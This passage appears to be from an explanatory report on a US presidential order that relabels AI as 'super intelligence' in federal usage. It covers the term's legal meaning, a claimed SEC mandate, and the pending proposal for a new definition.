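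According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" for now. The definition in federal law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set. This includes ordinary spam filters, so an agency that follows the order may have to call its spam filter "super intelligence". A safety official who reads the term in a federal report can no longer assume it refers to a system more capable than people.

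The order changes no statute, and Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that companies and the public can keep using the old term. But Trump wants the new term to spread further, and on 28 November he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make it mandatory, as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports.

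The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Arnold & Porter point out that the order leaves open whether the public will see the proposal, and that only Congress can change the existing definition. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some products might no longer fall under laws that now apply to all AI. Someone would also have to decide which systems qualified, as the expert panel would have done for OpenAI and Microsoft.
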